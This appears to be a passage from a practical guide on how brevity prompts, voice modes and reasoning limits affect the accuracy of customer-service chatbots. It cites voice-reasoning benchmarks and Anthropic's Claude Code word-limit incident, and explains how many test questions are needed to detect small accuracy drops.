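The most useful comparison is between the third and fourth rows. The customer hears about 45 words either way, but accuracy on the arithmetic problems differs by 24 points, depending on whether the model worked the problem out first. Training may explain part of the gap, since it changed the model that solved the problem in one case and only the model that shortened the solution in the other.

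The concise voice prompt lowered both answer length and accuracy, which resembles the suspected effect of assistant roles. But it combined a role with a request for brevity and a ban on equations, and the ban could easily lower accuracy on college physics. Woo and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored the prompt on hard questions and reasoned step by step, which probably helped their scores.

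The second pass can introduce new mistakes. When Woo and colleagues used a half-billion-parameter model to shorten Qwen's solutions as they were being written, SciBench accuracy fell to 42.1%, compared with 47.3% when a three-billion-parameter model did the shortening. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss when GPT-5 was paired with a faster model that turned GPT-5's reasoning into speech in instalments. The pair solved 59.1% of 115 competition mathematics problems, while GPT-5 alone solved 74.8% in text. On a test of recalling exact passages from long documents, the pair scored 0.2% and GPT-5 alone scored 80.8%, largely because the faster model rephrased text that had to stay word for word.

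In a shop, the details at risk are amounts, order numbers and voucher codes. A program can check that every number in the short reply also appears in the full answer, and can insert order numbers itself. The cost is moderate. Suppose the first pass uses 120 tokens of input and 200 of output, and the second uses 255 and 45. Replies for a thousand refunds would then cost $1.60, or $1.17 if the second pass uses a model that costs a tenth as much.

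### Sending hard questions to a longer mode

The last option is to sort the questions. A cheap model or a simple program decides whether a question needs calculation, sends the easy ones to a brief mode, and sends the rest to a mode with a reasoning trace. In the mug shop, suppose a fifth of questions are hard and cost $0.00182 each, the others cost $0.000175, and sorting costs $0.000125 per question. The average is

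0.2 × $0.00182 + 0.8 × $0.000175 + $0.000125 = $0.000629,

or 63 cents per thousand. Running every question with a 300-token trace would cost nearly three times as much, although most models write shorter traces for easy questions, so the real saving would be smaller.

Sorting questions by apparent difficulty fails when a hard question looks easy. "I bought four mugs for $54 and I'm returning one, how much do I get back?" is a single friendly sentence. If the brief mode gets half of such questions right and the longer mode gets 95%, a sorter that sends one hard question in ten to the brief mode lowers accuracy on hard questions to 90.5%. It is safer to sort by subject and send every question about money to the longer mode, though this produces a few unnecessary traces when customers ask what a mug costs.

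### Voice assistants, where the customer hears the delay

Long replies and long pauses are both a bigger problem in speech than in text. At about 170 words a minute, the rate of the recorded questions that Lin and colleagues used, a 42-word reply takes 15 seconds and a 154-word reply takes 54, and a caller can't skim either. If the model reasons silently first, the caller hears nothing and may think the line has dropped.

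The early results were poor. On the competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-realtime solved 6.1% in speech, while GPT-5 solved 74.8% in text. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the need to keep speaking, since a voice model can't take back a sentence the caller has already heard. But their figures suggest that the lack of reasoning before speech mattered more than speech itself, because GPT-4o, a text model that doesn't write a reasoning trace, solved only 10.4%. Extra time alone didn't help one weak open voice model. A thinking mode raised its response time from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average accuracy across five kinds of task fell from 1.7% to 1.5%.

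The gap was smaller on customer-service work. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models on 278 simulated retail, airline and telecom tasks. The models completed between 31% and 51% of the tasks with clear audio, and between 26% and 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% in text. An update, Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, puts the best voice score at 67% by April 2026, up from 30% in August 2025. The largest single gain, 29 points in about two months, came from an xAI reasoning model. Ordinary progress between models may explain part of that gain, but the new score is also higher than the 54% that GPT-4.1 achieved in text without reasoning.

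*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) put five commercial voice systems through a harder test, with banking, insurance, travel and other calls over simulated phone lines. The same xAI model came first, but completed only 49% of tasks on a single attempt. Agents that did less than the required work failed much more often.

*Don't Wait to Reply* (2026) varied the limit on reasoning tokens for two Qwen3 models in simulated medical consultations. Accuracy rose with the limit and was highest at an average of around 400 tokens per turn, which took about four seconds. Four seconds is a long silence on the phone, but developers can hide it in several ways.

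One is to start reasoning while the caller is still talking. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this can remove the extra wait but makes the model work with incomplete information. If the caller ends with "actually, make that two mugs", the earlier calculation no longer applies. Another is to reason while speaking, which works if the model finishes thinking about the next stretch of speech before the current one ends. A 25-word opening lasts about nine seconds, long enough for a model running at 100 tokens per second to generate nearly 900 tokens, which is more than it needs to calculate a refund. The opening must not include the amount, because the model is still working it out.

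Woo and colleagues shortened the wait by turning each piece of reasoning into speech as it arrived. The typical time before the model could start phrasing its first utterance fell from 8.1 seconds to 2.7, with almost no change in accuracy. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) describes a system that fills the silence with spoken remarks, which it starts or cancels according to how the reasoning is going. Its accuracy stayed close to that of a model that reasoned first and spoke afterwards. The system has to cancel remarks promptly, because one that continues after the answer is ready delays the answer.

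Commercial products now use similar methods. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes GPT-Realtime-2, which can say "let me check that" before its main response and defaults to low effort to limit delay. The newer GPT-Live models hand hard questions to a second model and keep the conversation going while that model works. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) suggests a light model for order updates and a stronger one for complex customer issues. Its sample program tells the second model to "Reply in two short spoken sentences", so the limit applies to what the caller hears.

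OpenAI advises developers moving an existing bot to this arrangement to split the old prompt between the voice model and the model behind it. For the mug shop, the instruction to be friendly goes to the voice model and the refund rule goes to the model behind it. GPT-Live-1 costs $0.05 a minute, so a three-minute call costs 15 cents before any reasoning, about 80 times the invented price of one refund with a trace. On the phone, sparing the caller a wait is a better reason to limit reasoning than saving money on tokens.

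### Anthropic's 25-word limit

The best-documented failure of a brevity instruction comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three separate changes.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April |
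| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic added the word limits when it released Opus 4.7, which it had found wordier than its predecessor. It thought the extra words made the model better at hard problems, but they also used more tokens. The new line in the prompt therefore capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and the final reply at 100, "unless the task requires more detail".

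Anthropic had tested the prompt internally for several weeks and found no regression on the evaluations it ran. While investigating the complaints, it used a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

This was a brevity instruction in a coding tool, so it is not evidence that a role shortens answers or makes them worse. It is good evidence that a reasonable-looking word limit can reduce accuracy in a strong, recent model. Accuracy fell even though the models could reason before acting and the limit on final replies allowed exceptions. The first limit had no exception, and it applied to the text a programming agent writes between actions. That text is a kind of working, where the agent may note what it has found and what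 to do next. However, Anthropic gave only one figure for the whole instruction, so the 100-word limit on final replies may have caused some or all of the drop.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. A company that runs many evaluations will find some declines by chance. If 20 independent evaluations each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Seeing the same drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation, and withdrawing one line was an easy precaution.

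Lowering the default effort was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic knew about the tradeoff and accepted it. Some users had found that Claude Code thought for so long at high effort that it appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much less delay on most tasks. After the change, users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored the higher default. A shop that lowers the effort setting to speed up its bot should expect few customers or staff to raise it for a difficult refund.

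The third change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Single-question tests could not have found this bug. The three changes also affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline, and ordinary variation in feedback hid them at first.

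### What to test, and in what order

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, keep removing lines to test the effect of each one, and release risky changes gradually. Much of this also applies to small teams.

Many of the test questions should need several dependent steps, such as calculating a refund on an order with a discount, a voucher and two partial returns. The developer should score these separately from simple questions, such as those about opening hours, so that the easy questions don't hide a drop in accuracy on the harder ones. Some questions should come at the end of a conversation about something else, since an earlier turn can shorten a model's reasoning.

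Each comparison should change one thing. The best starting point is the full prompt that customers get, with one line removed, because Anthropic found that the word limits caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing the line alone could have missed the effect. The mug shop's poor prompt would need four separate runs, each removing one of "fast, efficient", "Be concise", the 20-word limit and the request to give the answer first. A final run with all four removed is also worthwhile, since any one of them may be enough to keep the answer short.

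The developer should repeat the test for every model the shop might use, because success on one kind of task is a poor guide to success on another. A shop that chose its model or prompt on school arithmetic alone could easily choose badly. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in conversations with simulated users. Qwen 3.8 came second in mathematics tutoring, with 97.8%, but 17th in customer service, with 60.5%. Gemini 3.8 came first in customer service, with 94.2%, but 16th in mathematics.

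### How many questions are enough

A loss of three points is easy to miss. To see how many questions a test needs, compare two prompts on the same questions and count only those where one prompt gives the right answer and the other doesn't. Let *D* be the share of such questions and *δ* the true drop in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the number of questions is about

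n = (1.96 √D + 0.84 √(D − δ²))² / δ².

The figure 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk and 0.84 sets the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. The two square roots describe the random variation in the result when the prompts are equally good and when the drop is real. If the prompts disagree on 10% of questions and the drop is three points, then

n = (1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √0.0991)² / 0.03² ≈ 870.

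With 870 questions, the model would answer about 57 correctly only with the old prompt and about 30 correctly only with the new one. McNemar's test, which Lin and colleagues used to compare text and voice, checks whether chance could plausibly explain a split that uneven. The table gives the number of questions for other cases.

| True drop | Prompts disagree on 5% | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
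| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 3 points | 430 | 870 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 155 | 310 | 625 |

A test with 200 questions and 10% disagreement would detect a three-point drop only about 27% of the time. A developer could repeat it for weeks with new small sets of questions and never see a significant result. Anthropic didn't publish the sizes of its evaluations, so it's unclear whether small samples are why its first tests missed the problem. Even if the sample is large enough for the margin of error to equal the drop, such as 3,800 questions for a one-point drop, the test will detect the drop only about half the time.

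The developer won't know *D* in advance, but a pilot of 100 questions gives a rough estimate. Running the old prompt twice also helps, because randomness alone changes some of a model's answers. Averaging several runs per question reduces the disagreement caused by randomness but doesn't replace more questions.

A result of "no significant difference" should also come with a margin of error. If two prompts disagree on 10% of 870 questions, the margin is about 2.1 points, so even if they score the same, their true accuracy could differ by two points. The shop should decide before the test how much accuracy it would give up for shorter replies, and keep the prompt that shortens them only if the margin rules out a larger loss.

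This testing is cheap for refunds. A short program can generate 870 orders with different prices, discounts and returns, and calculate the correct refund for each. At the invented prices, running them once under both of the mug shop's prompts costs about 72 cents.
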